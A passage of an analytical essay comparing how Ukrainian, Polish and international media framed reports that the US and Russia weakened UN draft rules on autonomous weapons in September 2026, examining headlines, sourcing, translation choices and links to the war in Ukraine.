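# How Ukrainian and European media framed the US-Russian weakening of UN draft rules on autonomous weapons, September 2026

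## What happened in Geneva and how the news came out

On the night of 4–5 September 2026, government delegations at the United Nations in Geneva agreed on a text about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The term in UN documents is "lethal autonomous weapons systems"; campaigners call them "killer robots". The text is non-binding but may serve as a basis for treaty negotiations. In the last hours of the talks, the United States and Russia got several safeguards removed. According to the Washington Post, one of these called for a person to check targets identified by an AI system before an attack.

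News agencies reported an agreement among 128 states on 5 September, and three weeks later the Post described how the two powers had weakened it. Media in many countries covered the story, including the Ukrainian outlets Focus, UNN and Glavcom and the Polish technology site Spider's Web. Ukrainian newsrooms had an obvious reason to care, since Ukraine is at war with Russia and drones cause a large share of the deaths. It is harder to tell whether their coverage reflects that concern, because journalists who retell a foreign report also take over much of its emphasis.

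### The treaty, the expert group and the consensus rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty through which states restrict or ban weapons that they consider indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Its separate protocols cover landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things. It had 128 member states in 2026, including all the major military powers. The Government of the Netherlands stresses their membership in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* because some other weapons treaties lack them. In 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, which began work in 2017. Despite its name, the group consists of states, represented by diplomats, officers and government lawyers. The Red Cross, campaign groups and academics attend as observers.

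In 2023 the member states gave the expert group three years to produce "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group was to write the building blocks of a future agreement and leave open whether it would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 and kept revising a common draft as the talks went on.

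Even the definition of the weapons took years. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft of December 2025, describes a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The version that states finally adopted defines the weapons by capability. On the last day, In den Bosch explained that a system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter, according to the United Nations transcript, which was produced by speech recognition and is not an official record. He also said that a weapon counts as autonomous if the people planning an attack give it only a class of targets and it works out which objects in that class to hit, whereas planners who pick out a particular enemy formation have chosen the targets themselves.

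The expert group takes no votes and adopts a text only if no member state objects. Any delegation can refuse to accept the text unless a sentence is removed, and the others must then choose between dropping the sentence and having no text at all. Earlier agreement on a paragraph offers little protection, because the group worked on the understanding, recorded in its 2025 draft, that nothing had reached consensus until everything had. A few states could therefore reopen in one night paragraphs that the rest had treated as settled.

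A threat to block agreement is more effective when it comes from a government that would not much mind leaving without one. The US and Russia favour national guidelines over binding international rules, according to a Reuters story in Asharq Al-Awsat, *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026). States that wanted strong safeguards could also have refused the weaker text, but those that wanted a treaty had more to lose if the talks collapsed. Campaigners had complained about this before. *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (Varella, 2024), an editorial for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, wrote of "the minority rule" after a session in August 2024.

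The text binds nobody because the expert group never had authority to negotiate a treaty, as the French delegate reminded colleagues during the final week. Turkey put on record that the text creates no new legal obligations and that the word "must" in it refers to duties states already have. Binding rules would need a further decision. The expert group could only recommend that the CCW's Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November, endorse its work and decide by consensus what should follow. That conference ended with an agreement to hold more talks but no firm commitment, as CNA reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

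### The final session

The chair had circulated a first version of his report on 7 July. The International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed it in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) as a fair record of where states had converged. On 1 September, the second day of the session, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch urged delegations to adopt the draft text as it stood or strengthen it. Her statement, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), lists what the draft contained before the cuts. The draft required a responsible chain of command to ensure that a human could assess whether an attack complied with the law and with ethical considerations. Users would have to limit a weapon's targets, area, duration and number of engagements. Only a human would be able to change its targets or mission, and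 there would have to be a way to switch it off. Autonomous weapons would also have to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

Some of those adjectives were already in dispute. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegate said on 2 September that "predictable" and "explainable" have separate technical meanings, which made drafting awkward. In the delegate's view, a system needed to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects within the law. This was a reasonable point, and it shows that a state could question the wording without wanting unpredictable weapons.

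The chair, In den Bosch, presented a revised draft on the morning of Thursday 3 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that he had removed an entire paragraph, which according to Austria dealt with manufacturing among other matters. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" in it because "shall" is treaty language, while the softer "should" risked diluting obligations that states already had. Because the group works by consensus and neither word was workable, he left the subject to future negotiations.

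Most of the states that spoke that day were willing to accept what remained of the draft. South Korea's delegate said that the group had reached its destination. Switzerland called the draft the minimum basis for going forward and warned that any further deletion would jeopardize the whole package. Brazil said much the same. The chair moved discussion of the most sensitive paragraphs, those on the human role, to an informal meeting that evening.

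On Friday 4 September the agreement looked doubtful. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), a Reuters report written during the talks, cited two diplomatic sources who said that the US and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. The US had also made formal diplomatic approaches to at least six countries to win support for its position. One diplomat read this as a sign that the US wanted a consensus on its own terms and was not trying to wreck the meeting. The US argued that international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, already provides a framework for autonomous weapons.

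Later that day the chair suspended the formal session, proposed to "stop the clock" and asked delegations to reconvene in another room at 19:30 to finish and adopt the report. Stopping the clock is a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its last day and still count as having ended on time. It probably explains why sources differ on the date. The chair and *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis on EJIL: Talk!, date the adoption to 4 September, whereas Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

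### What the text lost and what it still requires

The Post and Human Rights Watch published lists of the deletions that only partly overlap. The Post named three: the requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, the requirement to take ethical considerations into account, and human review of targets identified by AI. Human Rights Watch also reported the loss of predictability, reliability and ethics. Its list added explainability and traceability, which help investigators work out why a system attacked something and who is responsible. It said that references to design and development had been removed, and that the text now referred only to international humanitarian law rather than to international law in general. The broader wording would also have covered human rights law.

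Human Rights Watch's list of deletions does not include human review of targets, so the Post is the main source for the most striking deletion. Delegates' public statements are consistent with its account but do not confirm it. When the CCW's preparatory committee met the following week, Panama regretted the absence of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

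The text still gives humans a role. Presenting it to that committee, In den Bosch listed a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and a description of how people exercise them. He also mentioned measures on responsibility and accountability, and steps to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. Those steps are based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect, which partly replaces the earlier terms "predictable" and "explainable". Human Rights Watch criticises the text but counts the passage on human control among its merits, along with restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law.

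What this requires in practice depends on how it is read. During the session, the wording changed from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer modifies "control". Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new because the text elsewhere makes clear that humans exercise the control (United Nations transcript). Turkey stated for the record that the phrase does not call for constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a commander may set the limits of a mission in advance and let the weapon choose its targets within them. The provision on human review, as the Post described it, would have required a person to review the machine's choice before the attack. According to a commentary on the website of the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, the final report does little more than restate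 existing humanitarian law.

### An agreement in early September, an exposé at the end of the month

The first reports treated the outcome as a flawed success. Reuters led on 5 September with the 128 states and the prospect of international rules, and called the agreement a significant step after more than a decade of talks. Lower in the story, Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots said that states' work on the text had been "substantially diluted in the last hours". The story named the US and Russia as opponents and said that Washington had sought flexibility on human judgement. It also listed Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as places where the use of such weapons was causing alarm, and Asharq Al-Awsat ran it under a photograph of smoke over Kyiv after a Russian drone strike. Newsrooms could therefore link the Geneva talks to the war in Ukraine from the start,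 without needing a Ukrainian editor to make the connection.

*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), in Pakistan's Express Tribune, similarly opened with the announcement by the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen. It also reported that the text was not yet public. Journalists therefore could not compare the adopted version with the draft, and had to rely on campaigners who had followed the talks to tell them how much weaker it was.

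The Post's report of 26 September filled that gap. It drew on three unnamed people familiar with the closed-door talks and on documents the paper had seen. Two articles retell the report at length. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) comes from an Indian news agency, and 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026) appeared on the Chinese portal Ifeng. Any detail that both credit to the Post almost certainly comes from its report.

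| Detail credited to the Post | IANS | 凤凰网 |
|---|---|---|
| Three unnamed sources and documents | Yes | Yes |
| Revision on the final day | "Nearly 15 hours" | Final day, no number of hours |
| Cameras off, civil society observers out of the room | Yes | Yes |
| About ten lawyers each for the US and Russia | Nearly twice as many as many other countries had | Nearly twice the number of diplomats in other delegations |
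| Edits too fast for small delegations | No | Yes, and in the headline |
| Deletion of "predictable" and "reliable", ethics, and human review of targets | Yes | Yes |
| No reply from the US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry or the UN | Yes | No |
| Pentagon revising its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes, noting that the directive resembles the deleted provisions |
| Earlier Post report that a chatbot made by the US company Anthropic helped to find nearly 1,000 targets in Iran | Yes | No |

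The retellings contain far fewer quotations than facts. Apart from the two adjectives, they include one warning, that weak rules could let machines make life-and-death decisions without human control, increase harm to civilians, reduce accountability and speed the slide into automated warfare. IANS attributes the warning to Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, while 凤凰网 attributes it to unnamed experts in the Post's report. No American or Russian official explains the deletions in either version.

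Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* for the South Korean broadcaster SBS, writes that the diplomats revised the text during the final 15 hours of the negotiations, which differs slightly from the IANS wording. The talks also cannot have been closed for the whole of the last day, because the UN has a transcript of the formal session in which the chair explained the definition. But the core of the account has support beyond the three anonymous sources. Reuters had reported late American and Russian deletions on 4 September, and Human Rights Watch named both countries as having insisted on changes. The Post added the scene in the closed room, the documents and the provision on human review.

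### Framing and domestication

Asharq Al-Awsat headlined the outcome of the night's talks "States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva", while IANS headlined the same outcome "US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards". Both headlines are accurate, but they give readers different ideas of what happened. Communication scholars call this framing. Robert Entman's much-cited 1993 article, *Framing*, defines it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent in a text. In his account, a frame can define a problem, identify a cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. In coverage of Geneva, the problem might be machines that kill without supervision, or a treaty process in trouble. The cause might be two governments, or a rule that lets any government block the rest. A single verb, such as "weaken" or "force", may convey the moral judgement. The remedy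 might be a treaty, though many short news items offer none.

Domestication means recasting foreign news to relate it to the concerns of the home audience. Michael Gurevitch, Mark Levy and Itzhak Roeh described it in 1991 in *The Global Newsroom*, a study of television stations that used footage from the same international exchange to tell different national stories. A Ukrainian report would domesticate the Geneva talks if it connected them with Russian drones over Ukrainian cities, quoted an official in Kyiv, or discussed what weaker rules would mean for Ukraine's own weapons.

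Both processes can be seen in an article's headline, summary, section, sources and order of facts. The headline and the summary beneath it show what an editor thought the news was, and many readers read nothing else. The section, whether war, world or technology, groups the article with other stories before anyone reads it. The choice of people to quote determines whose view of the cause and the remedy the article passes on. The order of facts also matters, because an article that opens with the lawyers and the darkened cameras reads differently from one that opens with the 128 states, even if both contain all the same facts.

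A second-hand report, one that retells another outlet's work and adds little, is best compared with its source. If the Post and a Ukrainian site both led with the two powers, the war isn't needed to explain the site's emphasis. A paragraph about the front that the Post did not have is much better evidence that the war shaped the site's coverage. Omissions are weaker evidence than additions, since an editor may cut a fact to save space, but they carry some weight when several outlets leave out the same fact, such as that the text still requires human control. Some details also indicate how the story reached an outlet. "Explainability" and "traceability" come from Human Rights Watch, so an article that mentions them but credits only the Post has probably drawn on an intermediary such as IANS, which combined the two accounts.

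## What the Ukrainian reports said: Focus, UNN and Glavcom

At least five Ukrainian outlets retold the Post's story within a day. The first report appeared at 21:33 Kyiv time on Saturday 26 September (early afternoon in Washington), and three more had appeared by 07:15 on Sunday. All five put the United States before Russia in the headline, as did the Indian agency IANS. A newsroom that wanted to present Russia as the main culprit could easily have reversed the order.

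### Three reports in one night

Focus, a general news site, published first and put the story in its military section. In its headline, *Смертоносна зброя* ("Deadly Weapons"; Kaduk, 2026) said the US and Russia had "opposed human control over AI's decisions on strikes". A second headline appears in the browser tab and in previews on X: "They want to let AI choose targets for deadly weapons". Both headlines describe what the two governments want, whereas the summary reports that they got human review of targets and the ethics requirement removed from the UN draft. This is a narrower claim than the first headline's, since a government can object to a compulsory check at one moment without opposing human control as such.

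The author, Andrii Kaduk, was careful to attribute the story. He did so six times before the first quotation, citing journalists, insiders, the Post and the Post's unnamed sources, and the headline ends with a dash and the word "media". But he left out that the Post had also seen documents, so the story seems to rest only on anonymous insiders.

He also cut the whole scene in the negotiating room, including the 15 hours of revision, the cameras, the observers who had to leave and the teams of lawyers. Focus readers learned that two powers wanted a softer text and got one, but not how two governments could prevail over all the others. Kaduk kept all three deletions that the Post named, as well as the non-binding status of the talks and the November meeting. He quoted only Verity Coyle, deputy director for arms at Human Rights Watch. The picture was a stock image from Pixabay. The Russian-language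 version, *Смертельное оружие* (Kaduk, 2026), had the same text and went online four seconds after the Ukrainian one.

UNN, a news agency, followed at 02:55 on Sunday, listing only itself as author. The report appeared in its main news feed between a story about Donald Trump and Patriot missiles and one about Russia's rejection of a German appeal to stop escalating the war. This reading of UNN's report is based on its headline and summary. The headline of *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ* (2026) begins "The US and russia have loosened the rules for combat AI" and adds that machines "may get more freedom to decide whom to attack". The Ukrainian verb *послабити* can mean "loosen" or "weaken", and the agency's English edition used "relaxed".

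UNN also wrote of "rules for combat AI", where IANS had written of weakened safeguards. Weakened safeguards suggest that someone has lost protection, while UNN's phrase suggests that a technology now faces fewer restrictions. "Combat AI" is also broader than "autonomous weapon", since it could include a chatbot that helps officers draw up a list of targets. The word "whom" in the headline narrows the meaning, because readers will picture people, though the deleted provision was about military targets, which include vehicles and buildings.

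In its two-sentence summary, UNN reports that the UN draft no longer requires a person to check the target before a strike, and that this may increase the risk of mistaken attacks and civilian casualties. The mention of mistaken attacks is UNN's most distinctive contribution. Coyle's warning applies even to weapons that work as intended, whereas UNN gives a more practical reason for a human check, which is that a person might notice the machine's error. UNN probably inferred this itself, because the longer retellings of the Post's article contain no such warning. Neither the headline nor the summary names the Post or Human Rights Watch, and both hedge only with the word "may".

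Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи* (2026), by Viktoriia Litvinova, appeared at 07:15 in the "HiTech" part of the site's technology section. Its headline translates as "AI gets more freedom: US and Russia changed the rules for using weapons". "Changed" is the most neutral verb in any of the five headlines, and the words before the colon show the direction of the change. Those words resemble UNN's, but without the "may". Glavcom's page records its last edit at 03:03, eight minutes after UNN's publication time, so an editor had probably finished the text overnight and scheduled it for the morning. One newsroom may have seen the other's headline, though "more freedom" is also an obvious phrase for the subject. The headline omits "autonomous", so on its own it could refer to the rules for any weapon.

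Litvinova's summary gave only Human Rights Watch's warning that weak rules on AI weapons "mean more civilian casualties and less accountability". It named the group but not the Post, which she credited with the news in the first paragraph.

Litvinova's article is the longest of the three and keeps nearly everything that Kaduk cut, including the scene in the negotiating room and one source's description of the process as death by a thousand paper cuts. Some details changed in her retelling. The photo caption gives the length of the negotiations as more than 15 hours, but that was only the final day of a week-long session. The opening calls the document a draft treaty, while a later paragraph describes the talks as advisory and a treaty as only a possible result. Litvinova also wrote that the two delegations had brought twice as many lawyers as other countries. The Post compares the ten or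 so lawyers with the entire "diplomatic presence of other delegations", which is a greater imbalance than the one she described.

Besides Coyle, Litvinova cited Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots and Richard Lennane, a disarmament adviser in the legal division of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Van Rooijen said that the US and Russia do not support legally binding rules and have disproportionate influence over the talks. Lennane argued that global treaties do affect how armies use weapons, and gave chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines as examples. Of the three outlets, only Glavcom offered a reason to think that a treaty would work. Litvinova did not mention that President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree in June 2025 to take Ukraine out of the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which makes them an awkward example there.

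She ended with several paragraphs of background under the heading "Artificial intelligence is already at war". Some of it concerns the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. In June Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the Pentagon had not published a new version by late September. She also mentioned Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly, in which he rejected a "globalist" scheme to control AI.

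### The lower-case "russia"

UNN's Ukrainian headline begins with the abbreviation for the United States in capitals, then writes Russia as "росія", with a small first letter. Ukrainian normally capitalises country names, but after the full-scale invasion of 2022 many Ukrainian writers and newsrooms stopped doing so for Russia as a mark of contempt. In September 2023 Ukraine's National Commission on State Language Standards ruled that the small letter is not a mistake in unofficial texts.

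The agency's news feed from the same night shows that this was a general habit. UNN also used lower case for Russia in a story about army recruiters in Thailand, for the Kremlin, and for the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, even when his name began a headline. Germany, Trump and the arms company Rheinmetall all kept their capitals. The spelling therefore reflects UNN's general view of Russia and is very weak evidence of how it saw the Geneva talks. It still has an odd effect in this headline, which names two governments as partners in the same act but shows contempt for only one.

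UNN's Russian-language version, *США и Россия ослабили правила для боевого ИИ* (2026), has the same headline but capitalises Russia. The Russian-language feed also capitalises "Россия" mid-sentence, but sometimes leaves Lavrov and the Kremlin in lower case. This looks more like incomplete adaptation of the Ukrainian text than a deliberate policy for readers of Russian, most of whom are presumably also Ukrainian. Focus, Glavcom and ZN.UA (the website of the weekly Dzerkalo Tyzhnia) all capitalised Russia in their Ukrainian reports.

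### ZN.UA and NV

ZN.UA published its version at 04:21 on Sunday, without a byline, in its technology section. Its headline, *США і Росія послабили правила контролю за автономною зброєю на базі ШІ*, says that the two countries weakened the rules for controlling AI-based autonomous weapons, and ends with "WP" for the Washington Post. It is more precise than UNN's headline because it names the class of weapon and the source. The summary lists what the document lost and doesn't predict the consequences. The picture is credited to ChatGPT.

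The article seems hastily put together. One sentence reads only "The US State Department, the Russian Foreign Ministry and the UN", with no verb. It was almost certainly meant to say that none of them had replied to the Post. ZN.UA kept the scene in the negotiating room but replaced the image of a thousand paper cuts with a flat phrase about many small edits. Its account of the talks names no participants or observers.

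ZN.UA also presented one of the Post's judgements as its own, writing that the weakening of the document shows that Washington and Moscow are trying to make the global rules less strict. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) contains the same judgement but introduces it with "The newspaper said". NV's English edition, which ran the story at 21:05 on Sunday, attributed almost every paragraph this way. Of the four outlets with a readable account of the Post's evidence, it was the only one to mention the documents.

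NV's headline led with the deletion of "ethical safeguards", whereas the Ukrainian-language reports led with, or soon came to, the deletion of a human check on targets. NV's photograph shows the co-founders of two AI companies, Hugging Face and Anthropic, at the UN Security Council on 23 September. The headline and photograph frame the story as part of a debate about how to govern AI, and the battlefield comes up later. NV filed the story under "Nation", with the tag "World".

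The longer text had room for an explanation that Focus did not give. NV quoted van Rooijen as saying that the US and Russia can block progress that "the vast majority of states" want. This nearly describes the consensus rule, which the article never names. Glavcom's phrase about disproportionate influence is vaguer. In Entman's terms, all these reports frame the conduct of two governments as the cause of the problem and say little about the procedure that gave each of them a veto.

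Focus, Glavcom and NV also left out that states had adopted the text three weeks earlier and that it still requires human judgement and control. A reader could easily conclude that the document was an unfinished draft that no longer gave humans any role. The omission may have started with the Post, because NV followed its article so closely that it would probably have included these facts if they had been prominent there.

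### One warning in several translations

NV printed Coyle's statement in English, which makes it easy to check how much the wording changed. In the original, Coyle warns that weak rules "could mean machines can make life-and-death decisions without human control" and refers to civilian "harm".

In Kaduk's translation, machines *will* make the decisions without human *participation*, where Coyle wrote "can" and "control". The change of noun matters more, because on Turkey's reading of the Geneva text, an officer can keep control of a weapon without taking part in its final decision to attack. Coyle's English allows for that distinction, while the Ukrainian version describes a machine acting with nobody involved. Litvinova kept both "can" and "control", but her summary for Glavcom changed "could mean" to "mean" and left out the mention of a slide into automated warfare.

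Both writers, like UNN, also changed "harm" to *жертви*, a word for victims that often means people killed. "Civilian harm" is a humanitarian term that includes injuries and destroyed homes, and it has no equally natural equivalent in everyday Ukrainian. The translators may simply have wanted an idiomatic sentence, but the word makes the Ukrainian warnings sound deadlier than the original.

### Where Ukraine comes into the story

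Focus, Glavcom and NV did no reporting of their own on the Geneva talks and cited no interview, document or official reply they had obtained themselves. ZN.UA's account of the negotiations also comes from the Post, and UNN's headline and summary name no Ukrainian source. All four outlets that credited the Post linked to the same article. None of them listed explainability or traceability among the deletions, so they probably worked directly from the Post.

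The hour partly explains this, since few officials answer questions about arms control late on a Saturday night and Glavcom had finished its text by 03:03. It does not explain why NV, which had most of Sunday, also added nothing from Kyiv.

Focus, Glavcom and NV did not say whether Ukraine had spoken in Geneva or wanted the safeguards at all, even though Ukraine is a party to the CCW and could itself have objected to the weaker text under the consensus rule. The closest thing to a position from Kyiv comes at the end of Glavcom's article, where Litvinova recalled that Zelensky had called for the war to end before AI, and not only people, starts to make decisions on the battlefield. This is a political argument for ending the war soon, and it does not commit Ukraine to any treaty wording.

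Glavcom also made the clearest connection with the front. After summarising the Post's reporting on American targeting in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza, Litvinova wrote that similar trends were increasingly visible in Ukraine, where both sides rely more and more on autonomous systems to hit targets. Neither NV nor IANS has this sentence, and she linked it to Glavcom's own coverage, so she very probably added it herself. It is the only sentence in the reports that acknowledges Ukraine's use of such weapons.

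The link in that sentence leads to a story based on the New York Times about "Ukraine's most powerful weapon", a system that is holding Russia back. At the foot of the page, Glavcom recommended a story about a Russian drone with AI that had killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) relays the New York Times account of those deaths, which experts believe were the first that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Human review of targets is supposed to prevent such deaths, but Litvinova did not use the incident in her argument. The page therefore presents Ukrainian autonomous weapons as a means of defence and Russian ones as killing civilians. Editors choose such links quickly and partly to attract clicks, so the links are weaker evidence of framing than her sentence about the front.

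The body of the Focus article does not mention the war in Ukraine, and Focus made the connection only through a link. After the last paragraph about the UN, Kaduk reminded readers of an opinion piece by the scientist Dmytro Chumachenko on how widely Russia already uses AI and how this helps it wage war. A second reminder was about the heads of three leading AI companies. Only the military section and the Chumachenko link relate the story to Ukrainian readers, and both point only to Russia. In ZN.UA's article, Ukraine appears in an inserted link about a free cyber-defence system from OpenAI. In NV's, it appears only in the appeal for donations at the end.

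Focus, Glavcom and NV did not mention a reported Ukrainian drone test from around mid-2024, which Small Wars Journal (2026) had described. In the test, a swarm of ten drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without human input in the final decision. If confirmed, it would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal weapons against people in combat.

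UNN also reported on Ukraine's own military AI. In UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data*, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says that the future of war lies in autonomous systems and that the government's task is to make drones more autonomous. Under the new arrangement, manufacturers may train their AI on photographs and videos from the front. Two days before its Geneva item, UNN ran a piece about Ukrainian combat units testing SPECTR, an AI platform for predicting the enemy's actions. Hours before the item, it published a story about Ukraine's first use of combat robots in Donbas. UNN thus covered military AI as both a Ukrainian achievement and an international danger within a few days, but its headline and summary on Geneva did not connect the two.

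### The five reports compared

| Outlet and time | Section | Main actor in the headline | Stated danger | Hedging | Mention of Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus, 26 September, 21:33 | Military | The US and Russia | Machines decide without human participation; more civilian casualties | "Media" in the headline; repeated attribution in the text | None in the body; a link on Russia's use of AI in the war |
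| UNN, 27 September, 02:55 (headline and summary only) | Main news feed | The US and "russia", then machines | Mistaken attacks and civilian casualties | "May" in both; no source named | None |
| ZN.UA, 27 September, 04:21 | Technology | The US and Russia | Unspecified risks of AI in weapons | "WP" in the headline; one of the Post's judgements given as fact | A link on cyber-defence aid |
| Glavcom, 27 September, 07:15 | Technology ("HiTech") | AI, then the US and Russia | More civilian casualties and less accountability | None in the headline; the summary names Human Rights Watch | Both sides' weapons at the front; Zelensky's remark; a link on the Zaporizhzhia deaths |
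| NV, 27 September, 21:05 | Nation, tagged "World" | The US and Russia | Decisions without human control; more civilian harm | None in the headline; almost every paragraph credits the Post | Only in the appeal for donations |

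## Spider's Web and the phrase "two countries against the rest of the world"

The phrase comes from the Polish headline of Spider's Web's *Sztuczna inteligencja ma decydować o śmierci. Dwa kraje kontra reszta świata* (2026), which translates roughly as "Artificial intelligence is to decide about death. Two countries against the rest of the world". Maciej Gajewski published the article at 16:00 on Sunday 27 September (17:00 in Kyiv), more than nine hours after Focus, UNN, ZN.UA and Glavcom had published their reports. They cannot have taken the phrase from him, and none of their headlines contains anything like it.

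### The nearest Ukrainian wording

The headlines in Focus, UNN, ZN.UA and Glavcom pair the US with Russia but mention no other countries. NV published four hours after Gajewski, but its headline doesn't contrast the two countries with the rest of the world either. A search for the phrase in Ukrainian found no other outlet that used it, although a single search could easily miss a small site or a social media post.

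The closest headline comes from a report by the news agency UNIAN. The site InternetUA reposted it on Sunday afternoon as *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), or "Russia and the US are jointly sabotaging the convention on military AI". It is the only one of the six Ukrainian headlines that puts Russia first. The report's opening sentence reverses the order to "the US and Russia", and the next sentence has "Washington and Moscow". InternetUA may have altered the headline, as sites that repost agency copy often do.

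"Sabotaging" is the harshest verb in any of these headlines because it implies that the two governments wanted the talks to fail. The headline ends with the Washington Post's name, which suggests that the verb is the newspaper's, but NV's long retelling of the same article contains no such accusation. UNIAN also wrote that the two countries "are seeking" deletions from an international treaty, although the text was non-binding and states had adopted it three weeks earlier. Its report is otherwise better than Focus's. It mentions the documents the Post had seen, the 15 hours of revision and the small delegations that could not keep up, and it translates Verity Coyle's warning without making it stronger.

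UNIAN's headline describes two countries acting together but doesn't mention anyone opposing them. The closest Ukrainian source for "the rest of the world" is Nicole van Rooijen's remark in NV about "the vast majority of states", which referred to states that favour a binding treaty, not to every other country.

The Post's own headline may have suggested the contrast. NV links to the Post's article, whose web address contains the words "how us russia weakened global effort regulate killer ai", and newspapers usually derive such addresses from a headline. Gajewski's summary begins "The United States and Russia jointly weakened the regulation of 'killer AI'", which is close to a translation. If he or an editor at Spider's Web had the Post's wording in view, the Polish headline's "two countries against the rest of the world" sharpened it by turning the weakening of a global effort into a contest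 between two countries and everybody else.

### What the headline does

The headline doesn't name the two countries, so readers have to go on to the summary to learn that they are the United States and Russia. Withholding names is a common way to win clicks, and Spider's Web does it often. Below the second paragraph, the site recommends three other articles, each with a headline of two short sentences. One translates as "A car giant is building missiles for Patriots. The pace is record-breaking", and doesn't name the company, General Motors. Another says that the French have sent "an unusual machine" over the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land along the border between Poland and Lithuania, and that only four such aircraft exist.

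Spider's Web used another two-sentence headline in October, *Pralka ma więcej zabezpieczeń niż AI. Microsoft chce nowych zasad* (2026), or "A washing machine has more safeguards than AI. Microsoft wants new rules". The terse, dramatic style of the September headline therefore owes a good deal to house style, and it would be a mistake to read it as a considered judgement on the Geneva talks. Still, the site could have used a different two-sentence headline, and it chose one about a contest.

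*Kontra*, like "versus" in English, is used for matches and court cases, which have two sides. It puts all the other states on one side, including those that said nothing in Geneva and those, such as Turkey, that had their own reservations. It also leaves out the outcome, an agreement that included the US and Russia. In the announcement reproduced by The Express Tribune, the Dutch foreign minister said that 128 states had "reached consensus".

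The first half of the headline is harder to translate. In Polish, the verb *mieć* ("to have") with an infinitive can express a plan, an obligation or hearsay, so *ma decydować* can mean that AI "is to decide", "is supposed to decide" or, less naturally here, "reportedly decides" about death. Most readers will take it as a plan, but nobody in Geneva proposed that machines should decide who dies, and humans still have a role under the adopted text.

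The summary puts the US and Russia on the same side, which is the most surprising part of the story for a Polish reader. Poland relies on the US for its defence and regards Russia as the main threat to its security. Recommended articles on the same page reflect this view, covering American-designed Patriot missiles and NATO aircraft near the Lithuanian border. The site may have chosen the story partly because it departs from the usual rivalry between Washington and Moscow.

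Le Poidevin had already paired the two countries on 4 September, three weeks before the Post's story, in a Reuters headline that began "Opposition by US and Russia". Gajewski went further by using the word *wspólnie* ("jointly") in both the opening and the summary. "Jointly" suggests that the delegations coordinated, whereas the Reuters wording could also describe two delegations that wanted similar deletions for different reasons. NV reports that both delegations revised the text during the same 15 hours, but it does not describe an arrangement between them. The hidden description of the lead picture in Spider's Web reads "Russia United States agreement combat AI". "Agreement" could refer to the UN text or to a deal between the two governments, and the word order makes the deal the likelier meaning.

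### From chatbots to the battlefield

Gajewski opens by saying that when "we" talk about artificial intelligence, we usually think of chatbots, image generators and the race between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some people worry about their jobs, he writes, while others are excited by models that can write code or replace telephone helpline staff. He then says that a potentially much more important debate is going on about the use of AI in war. He assumes his readers follow AI as a consumer product and an industry, and need a reason to care about a UN meeting in Geneva.

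He then reports that American and Russian representatives together significantly weakened a draft document on AI in war. He presents this as fact and does not mention the Post at this point, although the Ukrainian reporters who had an account of the talks credited it early. He writes that the question is whether a human will still take the final decision to use lethal force or whether "we" will hand it to algorithms. This is a large step from the news, because the previous sentence described what two governments did and this one gives the choice to humanity as a whole.

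Under the heading "This is no longer a discussion about the future", Gajewski argues that the biggest mistake is to treat the matter as one more academic debate. He concedes that five or ten years ago, people could shrug and leave autonomous weapons, which seemed to come from futuristic video games, to the next generation. "But the world has sped up," he writes, and gives three examples to show that AI is already part of military operations.

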